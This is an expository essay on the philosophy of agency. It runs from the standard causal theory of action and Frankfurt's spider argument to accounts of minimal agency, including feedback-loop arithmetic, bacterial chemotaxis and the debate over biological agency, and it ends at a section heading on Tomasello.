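# Kinds of agency: from minimal goal-directed behaviour to intentional, rational and moral control

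## What the word "agency" covers

Agency is the capacity to act, rather than merely be moved or changed, and an agent is a system that has this capacity. Philosophers have written about action since Plato and Aristotle. Psychologists, neuroscientists, biologists and engineers now use the word too, often for different things. In its broadest sense it applies almost everywhere, since anything that causes a change in something else can be said to act on it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry. Most writers want a narrower sense but disagree about how narrow it should be.

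The same outward event, a sudden left turn by something moving in a straight line, can come about in different ways. A stone rolling down a hill turns because a root deflects it. A speck of dust in still air turns because chance collisions with air molecules push it that way. A man flinches to the left at a loud bang before he has had time to think. A dog running after a ball turns when the ball bounces off a wall, and turns back a little when it overshoots. A walker at a fork imagines the river path and the woodland path, then takes the river path. A cyclist swings left onto the pavement and knocks somebody over, and people are entitled to ask her why she did it and to blame her if she has no good answer.

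An observer who saw only the paths might be unable to tell these turns apart. The lecture notes *The Problem of Action* describe a similar pair of falls. You trip and fall down a flight of stairs, and Buster, noticing how much sympathy you got, expertly throws himself down after you. His fall is an action, although it looks like a second accident.

Ferrero (2022), in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*, distinguishes mere happenings from doings. The stone and the dust are cases of happenings, while the dog, the walker and the cyclist are cases of doings. The flinch is harder to place, since it comes from the man's own body and may well protect him, yet he neither starts it nor can easily stop it. The dog and the cyclist also differ greatly. Ferrero argues that a dog that chases you may have a reason to do so, but it does not recognise the reason as one, and nobody could sensibly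 demand a justification from it, whereas a human being who chases you owes one.

Chance alone does not give an agent control. As Adlam, McQueen and Waegell note in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025), an entirely random selection is of no use to an agent pursuing a goal. This objection also applies to the swerving atoms with which the Roman poet Lucretius hoped to make room for free will.

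### The standard theory of action

Philosophers of action in the twentieth century mostly studied people like the walker and the cyclist. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held, as Ferrero explains in *Action* (2008), that an action is intentional when a particular sense of "Why?" applies to it, the sense in which an answer gives a reason for acting. When asked why he flinched, the man can only name a cause, the bang. The walker can say she went left because she wanted to see the river. If she says "no particular reason", she still accepts the question. She need not have rehearsed her reason, and it need not be a good one.

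Anscombe denied that reasons are causes in the ordinary sense. Donald Davidson, an American philosopher, replied in 1963 that they must be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry illustrates his argument with Larry, who goes to Gus the barber. Larry wants a haircut and believes he can get one at Gus's. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Either desire, with its matching belief, would make sense of the trip, but Larry in fact went for the haircut. According to Davidson, this is true because the desire for a haircut and its matching belief caused him to go, and the desire for soda did not. Opponents have tried to identify the reason Larry acted on without appealing to causes, by asking whether he would still have gone if Gus had stopped cutting hair. Most philosophers of action have sided with Davidson.

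Davidson's account also covers things people do without meaning to. Someone flips a switch, which turns on the light, which alerts a burglar she does not know about. For Davidson, this is a single event under three descriptions. She intentionally flipped the switch and lit the room, but she did not intentionally alert the burglar. Alerting the burglar is still something she did, because the same event is intentional under at least one description. The man's flinch is not intentional under any description, so it is not an action.

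These ideas make up what philosophers call the standard theory of action, on which an action is a movement that the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions cause in the right way. Davidson at first explained action by beliefs and desires alone. Many later writers, following Michael Bratman, hold that intentions play a separate role in producing action. A person may want clean teeth and believe that a dentist could clean them, yet not go for months, until she forms an intention to go. The standard theory also yields an account of agency, on which a being is an agent if it is internally organised so that such states would cause the matching movements in the right way.

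The theory includes the phrase "in the right way" because of a case that Davidson himself described in 1973. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. This want and this belief so unnerve him that his hand loosens. The case meets the theory's other conditions, since a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it cause a movement that does satisfy it, but the climber did not let go intentionally.

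Philosophers have proposed several repairs. Alfred Mele requires the intention to be the immediate cause of the movement, which rules out cases where the intention causes an attack of nerves that then causes the movement. Others require the movement to be sensitive to circumstances. A man who meant to let go would open his hand differently if the rope were sticky, and would stop if he noticed a safety latch fastening it to his hips. The unnerved climber's hand would not adjust in either case. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, thinks that such repairs fail and that the case is troubling simply because the climber has lost control. He proposes to base the account of action on control rather than on finding the right mental causes.

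That conclusion goes further than the example supports. Di Nucci grants that a causal theorist may try to explain control by specifying the causal route more exactly, and several defenders of the standard theory, including Mele, have claimed to do so. The climber example does show that a fitting desire and belief are not enough, even when they cause the fitting movement, because something about how the movement unfolds also matters.

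### Frankfurt's spider

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that whether a movement is an action depends on whether the agent guides it while it occurs, not on what came before it. Guidance does not require constant effort. A driver coasting downhill, content with her speed and direction, guides the car as long as she is ready and able to correct it.

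Creatures much simpler than drivers seem to guide their movements in this way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a spider walking across a table directly controls its legs, which carry it from one place to another. If the spider is given an electric shock, its legs also move, but as McAdam puts it in *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* (2007), the spider is not moving itself, any more than a tree moves its branches in the wind. The contrast between doing and happening is as plain here as in the human case, even though few people would say that a spider has reasons for what it does.

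Frankfurt turned this observation into an objection to any theory that defines action through intention. A set of teaching slides, *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, reconstructs the steps roughly as follows:

1. In the life of a spider there is a contrast between what it does and what merely happens to it.
2. The contrast in a human life is the same one.
3. Spiders do not form intentions or deliberate.
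4. So intention cannot explain the contrast in spiders (from 1 and 3).
5. So intention cannot explain it in human beings either (from 2 and 4).

The argument is valid, so a defender of the standard theory has to reject a premise, perhaps the claim that spiders lack intentions. The lecture notes *Mind and Reality* ask whether we are sure of that claim, and direct students to a survey of spider cognition by Robert Jackson and Fiona Cross. Some philosophers would attribute desires and beliefs to an animal whenever that best explains its behaviour, but the best explanation is often hard to identify. Kim Sterelny has argued that drives, which need not involve any mental picture of a goal, can sometimes explain behaviour as well as desires do. Davidson would not have rejected the premise about spiders, since he thought that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires.

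The other candidate is the claim that the two contrasts are the same. McAdam gives some support to Frankfurt here. Most human action involves little thought. People turn on a tap, or open a window because they feel warm, without deliberating first. Such acts differ from a seizure because the person starts and controls the movement, and the spider's walk differs from its twitch in the same way. The defender can answer that a belief and a desire may cause someone to open a window without conscious deliberation, even if nothing similar happens in spiders. So it is natural to read the cases as showing a single contrast, but they do not prove that there is only one.

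A defender who denies it, however, is left with a less ambitious position. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the standard theory then explains one central kind of agency, intentional agency, and leaves room for more basic kinds. On that reading the spider is not a counterexample, but we still need an account of what kind of agency, if any, it has.

### Between animals and thermostats

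Agency is awkward to define because definitions tend to fail in one of two directions. If an agent must have reasons it could state, or beliefs of the sort that require language, then no spider, dog or human infant is an agent. Adlam and colleagues propose different but still demanding conditions. They require an agent to build a model of the world, use it to evaluate alternative actions, and reliably perform the one with the best expected result. They defend these conditions as a description of everyday human deliberation, and a walker deciding between two paths fits them fairly well. A spider that merely corrects its footing would not meet them.

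A broad definition of agency includes things that most people would not want to call agents. Ferrero notes that if agency is the power to make something happen, then the sun is an agent when it causes sunburn, and so is vinegar when it curdles milk. Requiring a goal may still leave thermostats in. Adlam and colleagues report that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook of artificial intelligence puts thermostats in the simplest of its five classes of agent, because a thermostat responds to what it detects by a fixed rule, switching on the heat when the temperature falls below the set point. The biologist Michael Levin goes further, arguing that a memory can count as an agent, since a traumatic memory may persist in the brain despite a person's efforts to suppress it. Anyone who finds these results absurd needs a further condition that spiders meet and thermostats do not, such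 as having a goal of one's own rather than one set by a designer.

Pacherie (2026) observes in *Agency* that philosophers trying to separate activity from passivity have usually taken human intentional action as their model, which makes it hard to give positive accounts of more elementary forms of agency. We could list everything the spider lacks compared with the walker at the fork, including language, foresight and an answer to Anscombe's question, and still not explain what the spider is doing when it steers. Pacherie therefore also asks what minimal conditions a simple piece of behaviour must meet to count as agency.

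### Three claims under the name of pluralism

Many writers conclude that there is more than one kind of agency, but they may mean any of three different things by this.

People who speak of kinds of agency may mean that agency comes in levels, each requiring everything the lower ones do and something more. For example, a cyclist who must justify her turn can also steer and could have chosen a different turn. Ferrero's 2008 chapter describes a similar spectrum, from a sunflower that tracks the sun and a bacterium that follows a glucose gradient, through the intelligent behaviour of higher animals, to adults who know what they are doing and why.

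They may mean that agency varies along several dimensions, so that one system can have more of one capacity and less of another. McAdam's discussion of weakness of will gives an example. A man plans and reflects at length, concludes that he ought not to do something, and does it anyway. Compared with a woman who opens a window without thinking, he has reasoned more but shown less self-control. On this view, we can't say which of them was more of an agent without specifying a dimension.

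Or they may mean that the word expresses different concepts, each suited to a purpose. Adlam and colleagues allow that different fields may need different concepts of agency, and they deny that any one of them is the correct one. Ferrero's 2022 introduction similarly distinguishes two uses of "intentional". The weak use means little more than goal-directed and applies to many animals. The strong use involves understanding one's goals as goals, planning, and being willing to give and ask for reasons. Two people who agree about everything a dog can do may therefore still disagree about whether it chased a ball intentionally, because they use the word in different senses.

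These claims need different kinds of support. If biologists found that animals' capacities vary independently of one another, that would count against a strict order of levels, but it would not show that the word "agency" has several meanings. Conversely, a lawyer and a biologist could use "agent" in two senses even if every creature fitted into a strict order of levels.

The choice of examples is one source of confusion about agency. O'Brien, in *Intentional agency*, remarks that the intentional agents we consider are usually also persons or moral agents, and that we tend to notice the features that make them so. We can then mistake other properties of adult humans for part of agency. One is consciousness, but having experiences is different from controlling behaviour. Even the experience of being in control, which Haggard (2026), in *Sense of Agency*, calls the sense of agency, is distinct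 from the fact of who did what. Another is moral standing. A moral agent is a being that others can hold answerable for what it does, while a moral patient is one to which they owe consideration for its own sake, such as a newborn child, who cannot yet answer for anything.

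## Minimal agency: when a movement is something the system does

A spider correcting its footing and a thermostat correcting the temperature of a room both compare a detected state with a reference state and act to reduce the difference. Engineers call this feedback control. A theory of minimal agency, meaning the least a system needs for its behaviour to count as its own doing, has to explain whether feedback control is enough and, if it isn't, what the spider has that the thermostat lacks.

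### Feedback control by numbers

A simple feedback loop fits on one line:

x(t+1) = x(t) + k(r − x(t)) + d

The temperature of a room at step t is x(t), and the reference temperature set on the dial is r. The gain k is the share of the gap between them that the heating closes in one step, and d is the change in temperature from all other causes during that step. At every step a sensor reads the temperature, the controller subtracts the reading from r, and the heating delivers k times the difference. Many household thermostats only switch a boiler on and off, but the arithmetic is easier to follow with a heater whose output rises as the room gets colder.

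Suppose the room starts at 16 degrees, with r = 20, k = 0.5 and no draught. At each step the heating closes half the remaining gap, so the temperature rises to 18, then 19, then 19.5, and continues to approach 20. A higher gain is not always better. If the device can cool as well as heat, k = 1.5 takes the room to 22, then 19, then 20.5, and k = 2 makes it alternate between 24 and 16 forever.

Now someone leaves a window ajar, and the room loses half a degree at every step (d = −0.5). From 16 degrees the temperature rises to 17.5, then 18.25, then 18.625, and it settles at 19, where the gap is one degree and the heating adds exactly the half degree that the room loses. In general the loop settles at r + d/k, so a larger gain k shrinks the shortfall without removing it. Engineers usually remove the shortfall by adding a second term that grows for as long as the gap lasts.

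Philosophers of biology have long used two features of such behaviour, persistence and plasticity, as marks of goal-directedness. Persistence is returning to a path after a disturbance. If a visitor holds the door open and the room drops from 20 degrees to 17, then once the door and window are shut, the loop brings it back to 18.5, then 19.25, and so on. Plasticity is reaching the goal by another path. Fulda (2025), in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, gives the example of a cheetah chasing a gazelle, which turns left if the gazelle jumps left and would have turned right had the gazelle gone right. Much smaller organisms also show plasticity. *Stentor roeseli*, a trumpet-shaped, single-celled organism, has several ways of avoiding an irritant and switches between them in a non-random order.

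The thermostat has persistence but very little plasticity in this sense. If the boiler breaks down, it does not shut the window or light a fire. An engineer could give it more plasticity by adding an electric heater and a rule for switching to it when the boiler fails, so plasticity comes in degrees, and machines can have a good deal of it. Some writers use "plasticity" more weakly, to mean reaching the same end from different starting points. The thermostat does have plasticity in that sense, since it would heat a room to 20 degrees from 12 as well as from 16.

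Persistence can also occur without a goal. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push, though it has no sensor and nothing to compare. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) point out in *Biological agency* that animals and plants reliably move towards death from many starting points, and that gravity keeps living things close to the ground, though neither outcome seems to be their goal. The thermostat is a better candidate for goal-directedness than the marble because it contains a reference value that is physically distinct from the actual temperature, so the room can fall short of that value.

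But an observer may be unable to find that value by watching the temperature. A controller set to 20 in the draughty room takes the temperature from 16 to 17.5, to 18.25 and eventually to 19. A controller set to 19 in a room with no draught produces the same series. The observer would have to measure the draught or open the controller to find out whether the heating is reaching its target or missing it by a degree.

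The equation also doesn't determine where the system ends. We could count the sensor alone, or add the boiler or the whole house. Nor does it specify who chose 20 degrees, or whether a cold room is bad for any part of the loop. The same is true of a car's cruise control. Theories of minimal agency differ mainly in which of these questions they address.

### Guidance by a part or by the whole

Frankfurt took guidance to be the mark of action, but he saw that guidance by something inside the agent is not enough for action. A person's pupils widen when the light fades and shrink when it returns. The widening serves a purpose and adjusts to circumstances, yet the person does not widen the pupils. According to Frankfurt, this is because a mechanism guides them and we cannot identify the person with that mechanism.

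The pupil reflex is a feedback loop. The human body runs many such loops, for blood sugar, body temperature and balance, and most of them are not things the person does. So feedback alone can't make a movement an action. The feedback has to belong to the agent in some further sense. For an adult human, we might explain that sense by pointing to her decisions, but we need a different explanation for spiders.

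The American philosopher Tyler Burge gave an account of primitive agency in "Primitive Agency and Natural Norms" (2009) and in his book *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). He defined it as coordinated behaviour by the whole organism that comes from its central behavioural capacities, and not purely from one of its subsystems. It requires no intention, belief or perception. Burge reserved the word "representation" for states that can be accurate or inaccurate about the world, and he thought that many simple organisms register light or chemicals without representing anything. On his account, a paramecium, a single-celled pond organism that swims by beating the tiny hairs on its surface in a coordinated way, can therefore act without representing where it is going.

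This sorts many cases as we would expect. It attributes swimming and eating to the organism, and digestion and the widening of a pupil to its parts. In an animal with a brain, "central" also has a rough anatomical meaning, because the brain brings together signals from several senses and sends commands to many muscles.

Single cells are harder cases. *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the gut, swims by spinning several whip-like filaments. While they spin in one direction, the cell runs forward in a fairly straight line. When some of them reverse, it tumbles and ends up pointing in a random direction. The cell compares the current concentration of a nutrient with that of a few moments ago and tumbles less often when the concentration is rising, so runs towards the food last longer than runs away from it. Receptors on the cell's surface and a short chain of proteins make this comparison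 and adjust the tumbling.

That chain steers the whole cell, which suggests that it is central. But an epileptic seizure can also move a whole body, and the person having it is not acting. If we look instead at what causes the movement, the chain looks like a subsystem, since it consists of only a handful of the cell's proteins. By that standard the cheetah might not act either, because particular circuits in its brain control the chase.

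A third reading defines "central" in terms of integration. On this reading, a mechanism is central to the extent that the condition of the rest of the organism changes what the mechanism does, as hunger changes how a spider responds to a moving insect. This is probably the most promising reading, but it makes centrality a matter of degree, so Burge's boundary between the organism's acts and the workings of its parts is no longer sharp.

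DiFrisco and Gawne doubt that anyone can test whether a whole organism causes something. In mammals, a small cluster of neurons largely controls the daily rhythm of sleep and waking, although we naturally describe sleeping as something the animal does. To show that the whole animal rather than some part produces an effect, an experimenter would have to disturb the whole while leaving the parts alone, and nobody can do that. This is a good objection to treating the whole as an extra cause alongside its parts. It has less force against the integration reading, since an experimenter can starve a spider, or alter a cell's metabolism, and record whether the steering changes.

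Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, do not require an agent to have a centre. They hold that a goal-directed thing is guided by a spatial field outside it, which for the swimming bacterium would plausibly be the nutrient gradient. Agency then depends on fields within the agent, and a system has more of it when more such fields are nested inside one another. On this view, agency is a matter of degree, with no boundary between agents and non-agents.

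### Three conditions

A different approach describes the organisation a minimal agent must have. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) complained that earlier definitions, many of them from robotics, used words such as "goal", "action" and "perceive" without explaining them. They proposed that a system is a minimal agent if and only if it meets three conditions, which they call individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. In their view, a bacterium swimming up a nutrient gradient meets all three. They do not discuss thermostats, but the conditions are easy to apply to one.

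Individuality means that a system itself defines the boundary between it and its surroundings. A table, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them, and a gas has a definite volume only because a container holds it. A bacterium, by contrast, makes its own membrane, which keeps in the chemicals whose reactions produce the membrane. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Barandiaran and colleagues quote, said that an organism owns its identity, whereas an artefact's identity is on loan from the people who use it.

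The thermostat fails this condition because a factory made its parts, and none of them produces or repairs any other. Whether the boiler belongs to the thermostat or to its environment depends on what the person asking wants to know.

Barandiaran and colleagues use a regress argument to defend the condition that an agent must mark itself off as an individual. If a system were an individual only because an observer marked it off, the observer would also have to be an individual, and a second observer would have to mark off the first, and so on. This shows that some individuals must mark themselves off, but not that every agent must. A householder who marks herself off could also mark off her thermostat, and the regress would stop with her. The condition therefore rests more on the idea that an act must have an owner than on the regress.

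Interactional asymmetry means that the system is a source of activity and does not merely undergo what happens. This is hard to define precisely. The source of the energy is not a reliable test, because a gliding bird uses hardly any energy of its own and is still flying somewhere. Statistical tests of whether changes in the system precede changes in its surroundings can also fail, because a person who dives off a cliff and one who falls off it move in almost the same way for almost the whole descent.

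Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define asymmetry by what they call modulation. They write S for the state of the system, E for the state of the environment and Q for all the conditions under which the two affect each other:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

The first two lines are symmetrical, because system and environment each change in a way that depends on both. The last line breaks the symmetry, because during some interval T the system changes some of the conditions (p) under which the exchange takes place. The diver's leg muscles push the body off the rock into free fall, and gravity then causes nearly all of the movement. The bird's small wing movements change how the wind carries it. The bacterium changes how often its filaments reverse, and so changes which water it meets next.

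The asymmetry condition does little by itself to separate a thermostat from a bacterium. A thermostat arguably meets it, because it changes how the boiler affects the room by opening and closing a valve. It doesn't supply the heat, but the bird doesn't supply the wind either. The room's temperature triggers every change, which could suggest that the environment is in charge, but a change in nutrient concentration also triggers the bacterium's response. Barandiaran and colleagues add that an agent must regulate its exchanges as a whole. A thermostat is not a whole in their sense, but that is the same reason it fails the individuality condition. They also concede that the modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a changed condition or as one more variable.

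Normativity means that the system can succeed or fail by a standard of its own. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease show why this is a separate condition. The person is an individual and her own body produces the tremors, but they don't succeed or fail by any standard of hers, and they are not actions. Moss (2024), in *Concepts of Agency*, describes an even less demanding notion from the philosopher Samir Okasha, on which a minimal agent is any source of action whose motive force is internal. Tremors would count as agency on that notion unless "action" already excludes them.

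A norm without activity is not enough either. When a cat moves close to her kitten to warm it, she meets the kitten's need for warmth, but the kitten itself does not act.

For the bacterium, the standard comes from its precarious existence. The reactions inside it run down unless it keeps taking in matter and energy, so it has to do certain things to go on existing, and it may fail to do them. A planet can't fail to follow its orbit in this way. The thermostat, set at 20 in a room that stays at 19, fails only by the householder's standard, since its own parts are no worse off. If she turns the dial to 5, it will keep the room at 5 just as well.

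Barandiaran and colleagues count a bacterium's chemotaxis (swimming in response to chemicals) as agency when it depends on metabolism. In experiments published in 1969, the biochemist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food. When a fixed chain of proteins turns the cell towards a substance whatever the state of its metabolism, the steering looks more like a reflex, and Barandiaran and colleagues admit that they have no settled account of reflexes. A bacterium may therefore meet their conditions for agency in only some of its swimming.

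They then combine the conditions into a definition. A system is an agent if it is a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so that any of them would run down in isolation. The system must also change its exchanges with the environment in ways that help to maintain some of those processes. The definition uses neither "goal" nor "action", so it avoids the circularity they found in earlier definitions.

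### Derived and intrinsic goals

The thermostat fails on normativity because its goal is derived, meaning that a designer or user sets it. An intrinsic goal arises from the system's own organisation or needs. Fulda attributes derived goals to thermostats and guided missiles and intrinsic goals to organisms, and he counts only systems with intrinsic goals as agents. Barandiaran and colleagues similarly hold that a system that merely optimises a function fixed from outside is not a model of an agent.

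Bacteria did not choose their goals either, as a sceptic may point out. Natural selection shaped them to seek sugar, much as an engineer designed the thermostat to keep a room at 20 degrees. But the thermostat's goal derives from somebody's wish for a warm room, whereas natural selection has no goals from which the bacterium's could derive.

The way a system now depends on what it does, rather than its origin, determines whether it has intrinsic goals. If chemists built a living cell from scratch to clean up oil spills, the cell would have a derived goal, because its makers wanted the oil gone. But it would also have to feed and repair itself to stay in existence, even if its makers lost interest in oil. So a designed thing could have intrinsic goals as well as derived ones.

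This makes self-maintenance look like the natural source of intrinsic goals, which has the advantage of explaining how a system can succeed or fail without anyone to judge it. We may still ask whether self-maintenance is necessary for agency or only typical of living things. A thermostat whose electronics stop working below 10 degrees benefits from its own behaviour, because heating the room keeps it running. But if the householder turns the dial to 5, it will let the room cool until it stops working, following its reference value perfectly up to that point. Its goal can conflict with its survival because someone else sets the goal, so benefiting from its behaviour does not by itself give the device a goal of its own.

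If every act had to help maintain the creature that performs it, some of what animals do would not count as acts, because it harms them. Males of *Antechinus*, a genus of small Australian marsupials, mate so frantically in the breeding season that they become anaemic, bleed internally and die soon afterwards. DiFrisco and Gawne cite experiments in which males kept away from females lived longer. *Antechinus* mating is plainly an act, so the requirement is too strict.

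A defender of self-maintenance could say that an agent has to be a self-maintaining system, but that its individual acts may serve other ends. That is plausible, but it gives up part of the 2009 definition, under which a system is an agent in a particular kind of exchange only if it regulates that exchange in a way that helps maintain the system. Fulda's broader list of what organisms aim at includes reproducing and completing a life cycle. This fits the marsupials better, but it raises the question of what these aims have in common if they are not all means to survival.

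Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, since other networks of processes, such as patterns of brain activity or social habits, might sustain themselves in a similar way. For them, an agent needs some kind of self-maintenance, and metabolism is only the clearest example. They give a good account of how self-maintenance can produce norms, but they do not show that it is the only thing that can.

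### Goals in a web of habits

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama (2025) try to explain goals without appealing to survival, such as looking for a glass of ginger ale at a party when water would meet the body's needs. They begin with habits. A habit maintains itself because each performance strengthens the nerves, muscles and surroundings that make the next one more likely. They say a single habit is more like a parasite than a person. But a large web of habits that support and constrain one another can, like a cell, have conditions for its own continuation, and these conditions supply norms for behaviour.

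In this account, a goal is a second-order constraint that shapes how the other constraints on movement work together for a time. It is neither an event that sets off a movement nor one of the habits. Barandiaran and Rama picture a ball on an elastic sheet. A push explains the ball's movement in one way, and the slope of the sheet explains it in another, because once the sheet has a dip, the ball will end up there from many starting points. The sheet also stretches under the ball as it rolls, so the movement changes the slope that guides it. Agency lies in the shaping of the sheet, and they warn against treating the ball as the agent.

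They do not let just any dip count as a goal. Whatever state a system ends up in would then have been its goal, and it could never make a mistake. Goals also go away when they are satisfied, whereas the bottom of a bowl stays where it is. They therefore add requirements on how goal-directed behaviour begins, continues and ends:

- It has to start in relation to a goal.
- While it continues, the agent must be able to compensate for disturbances or switch to another strategy.
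- When it stops, something suitable must follow. After a success the agent moves on to something else. After a failure it tries again, changes its method or gives up in a way that fits its other goals.

The middle requirement repeats persistence and plasticity, but the requirement about what follows success or failure is new. The party guest illustrates it. She looks for a drink in the refrigerator and the pantry, gives up on the house, tries a shop and finally gets one at a café. Each time she fails, she tries another means, or turns to a higher goal if no means remain. Once she has the drink, she goes back to find the glass she likes, because the drink was only half of what she wanted. A thermostat, by contrast, stops the heating at 20 degrees and restarts it at 19.5, and it has no other goal to turn to, however long the room stays cold.

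The account also allows that creatures can make mistakes even if they can't describe their goals. Towards the end of their first year, babies who have found a toy several times under one cloth will often reach for that cloth again after watching someone hide the toy under another. Psychologists call this the A-not-B error, which the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget made famous. Barandiaran and Rama argue that the babies' behaviour is properly goal-directed and that they make the mistake because they fail to coordinate the goal with an established way of reaching. The reach is a mistake by the standard of the baby's own search for the toy, so an observer doesn't have to supply one.

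It is less clear that a goal ultimately gets its authority from maintaining a web of habits. People sometimes try to break habits central to their lives, and a smoker who quits may disrupt her whole day. Barandiaran and Rama could reply that the wider web benefits in the end. But if any change a person makes can count as maintaining the web, the idea of maintenance no longer explains much. Their proposal also depends on nerves and muscles, so it applies to babies and other animals but not to the bacterium, whose goals would still have to be explained by its metabolism.

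### A test of how the rule changes

Because goals are hard to infer from behaviour, other researchers have looked for something easier to measure. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) sort systems by how they turn input into output. The lead author, Brett Kagan, works at Cortical Labs, an Australian company that builds computing devices from living neurons. One aim of the scheme is to compare such devices with brains and ordinary machines.

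A Class I system has no memory. Its output R is its input I multiplied by some factor α, plus random noise ε, so that R(t) = α(t)I(t) + ε(t). The factor may drift, but never because of the input. A Class II system transforms its input in a richer way and may retain traces of the past, while the rule of transformation stays the same: R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t). In a Class III system the rule itself changes as a result of what the system has done:

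R(t) = T_t[I(t)] + ε(t)

T_(t+1) = G(T_t, R(t))

Here G is the procedure that revises the rule T after each output. Kagan and colleagues claim that only Class III systems can be agents, but not that all of them are.

They tried the scheme on three simulated devices: a switch they call a thermostat; a memristor, which is an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it; and a memristor that also slowly adjusts its own sensitivity, as sensory receptors do. They fed each device a regular wave and plotted output against input. The switch gave fixed responses that didn't depend on earlier input. The plain memristor repeatedly traced the same loop, which is a sign of memory because the same input gives different outputs depending on what came before. The self-adjusting memristor also traced a loop, but its loop drifted over time.

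Two further measurements gave a similar result. As the input sped up from 0.1 to 10 cycles a second, the adjusting device's response changed markedly in strength, while the plain memristor's settled to a constant strength. The adjusting device also responded with a slowly growing delay, whereas the switch had no delay and the plain memristor had a small, constant one.

So the tests measure whether a system has memory and whether its way of responding changes over time, not whether it has goals. We can also learn little about real thermostats from the simulations, because the simulated switch turned on and off on a fixed schedule regardless of its input, like a heater on a timer. Kagan and colleagues also list on/off thermostats under Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats under Class II, although these are two names for the same sort of device.

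The boundary between the upper classes is also less firm than it looks. If the room's controller raises its gain k whenever the gap has lasted too long, we can say that its rule is changing, which puts it in Class III. Or we can treat k as part of the controller's state, alongside the temperature reading, and describe a single fixed rule for updating both. This works for any Class III system whose revising procedure G is fixed, because we can always move T into the state. Barandiaran and colleagues met the same problem with their notion of modulation. In practice, the difference may depend on whether some parts of a system change much more slowly than others. This is worth measuring, but the investigator has to choose where to separate slow from fast.

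The proposal is also hard to assess as a necessary condition for agency. *E. coli* would probably meet it, because it adjusts the sensitivity of its receptors to the background level of a chemical, and so would a thermostat that tunes its own gain. But if an insect pursued food by several routes and recovered from every obstacle, all by a rule that never changed during its life, Kagan and colleagues would have to deny that it was an agent. They give little reason for this beyond the idea that genuine agents handle information in a qualitatively different way.

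### Whether biological agency explains anything

DiFrisco and Gawne objected in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology* that even if bacteria meet some set of conditions for agency, biologists may gain nothing by saying so. They were criticising biologists and philosophers whom they interpret as believing that organisms direct their own development and behaviour in ways that neither physical mechanisms nor natural selection can explain.

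Their central argument is a dilemma. A bacterium seeks sugar because ancestors that did so left more descendants. If that is all we mean when we say it has a goal, natural selection explains the goal, the protein chain explains how the cell pursues it, and "agency" adds nothing. If we mean something more, we seem to credit the bacterium with a faint version of human planning, and there is no evidence for that. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept, which people have traditionally used to describe human behaviour.

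They support the dilemma with cases. Some insects lay their eggs on car bonnets, apparently mistaking them for water. The insects seem to be pursuing a goal at the expense of their offspring, but selection also explains this, since in the past, shiny horizontal surfaces were ponds. *E. coli* switches to digesting lactose when lactose is present and glucose is scarce. We may call this a choice, but we would expect the same of any system with two stable states, and a layer of heated fluid can switch between patterns of flow without choosing anything. Saying that a wound closes because the organism has the goal of healing doesn't explain why other wounds fail to close, whereas research into the signals between cells may.

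The most direct reply is *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, by the science writer Philip Ball. Ball agrees that agency arises from mechanisms and that natural selection produced it, but he denies that this makes the concept redundant. We still use the concept of photosynthesis even though we can describe how each molecule absorbs light and passes on electrons. Ball also sees natural selection as the precondition of agency, not a rival explanation of it. Selection may explain why foxes chase hares, but not why a particular fox gave up after a minute or why the hare turned left. To explain that, we need to know how tired each animal was, what it had noticed and how it weighed one need against another.

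Ball is right about selection. A biologist who knows that eyes are adaptations still has to find out how they work, and the same is true of pursuit. DiFrisco and Gawne accept this too, but they would leave the remaining questions to the study of mechanisms. The dispute is therefore over whether a general theory of agency could explain something about foxes, amoebae and white blood cells that separate studies of their mechanisms would miss. Ball hopes for a theory that would explain how organisms prioritise their goals and resolve conflicts between them, but he doesn't yet have a prediction to offer from it.

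Fulda suggests that if we know a predator is trying to catch its prey, we can predict that it will turn when the prey turns. The prediction is the same for a cheetah running on legs and an amoeba flowing around its food, even though their mechanisms have almost nothing in common. An experimenter can test it by moving the prey. Goals are therefore useful in explanation, at least where there are several ways of reaching them. DiFrisco and Gawne's worry still applies in cases like the draughty room, where different goals lead to the same behaviour and we can tell them apart only by examining the mechanism.

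Their objection is much weaker against the 2009 conditions, because Barandiaran and colleagues use mechanisms to define agency rather than treating it as a force that mechanisms leave out. DiFrisco and Gawne grant that theories of this kind describe something real, cells whose processes keep one another going, and object only that biologists could describe it without the word "agency". But the word is still useful to a philosopher who wants to know whether a movement is something the bacterium does or something that happens to it, even if biologists never use it in their predictions.

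They also attack the idea that bacteria must have a little agency because human agency evolved gradually. Flight evolved gradually too, but saying that the wingless ancestors of birds could fly slightly does not explain how. Ball answers that reserving the word "agency" for creatures that deliberate wins the argument by definition. Both seem to be right, so neither gradual evolution nor the word's psychological origin settles whether bacteria are agents. Anyone who sets a lower limit on agency, as the American psychologist Michael Tomasello does well above bacteria, has to defend it by what the creatures above that limit can do.

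## Acting on a goal and choosing between options: Tomasello's first two kinds of agency

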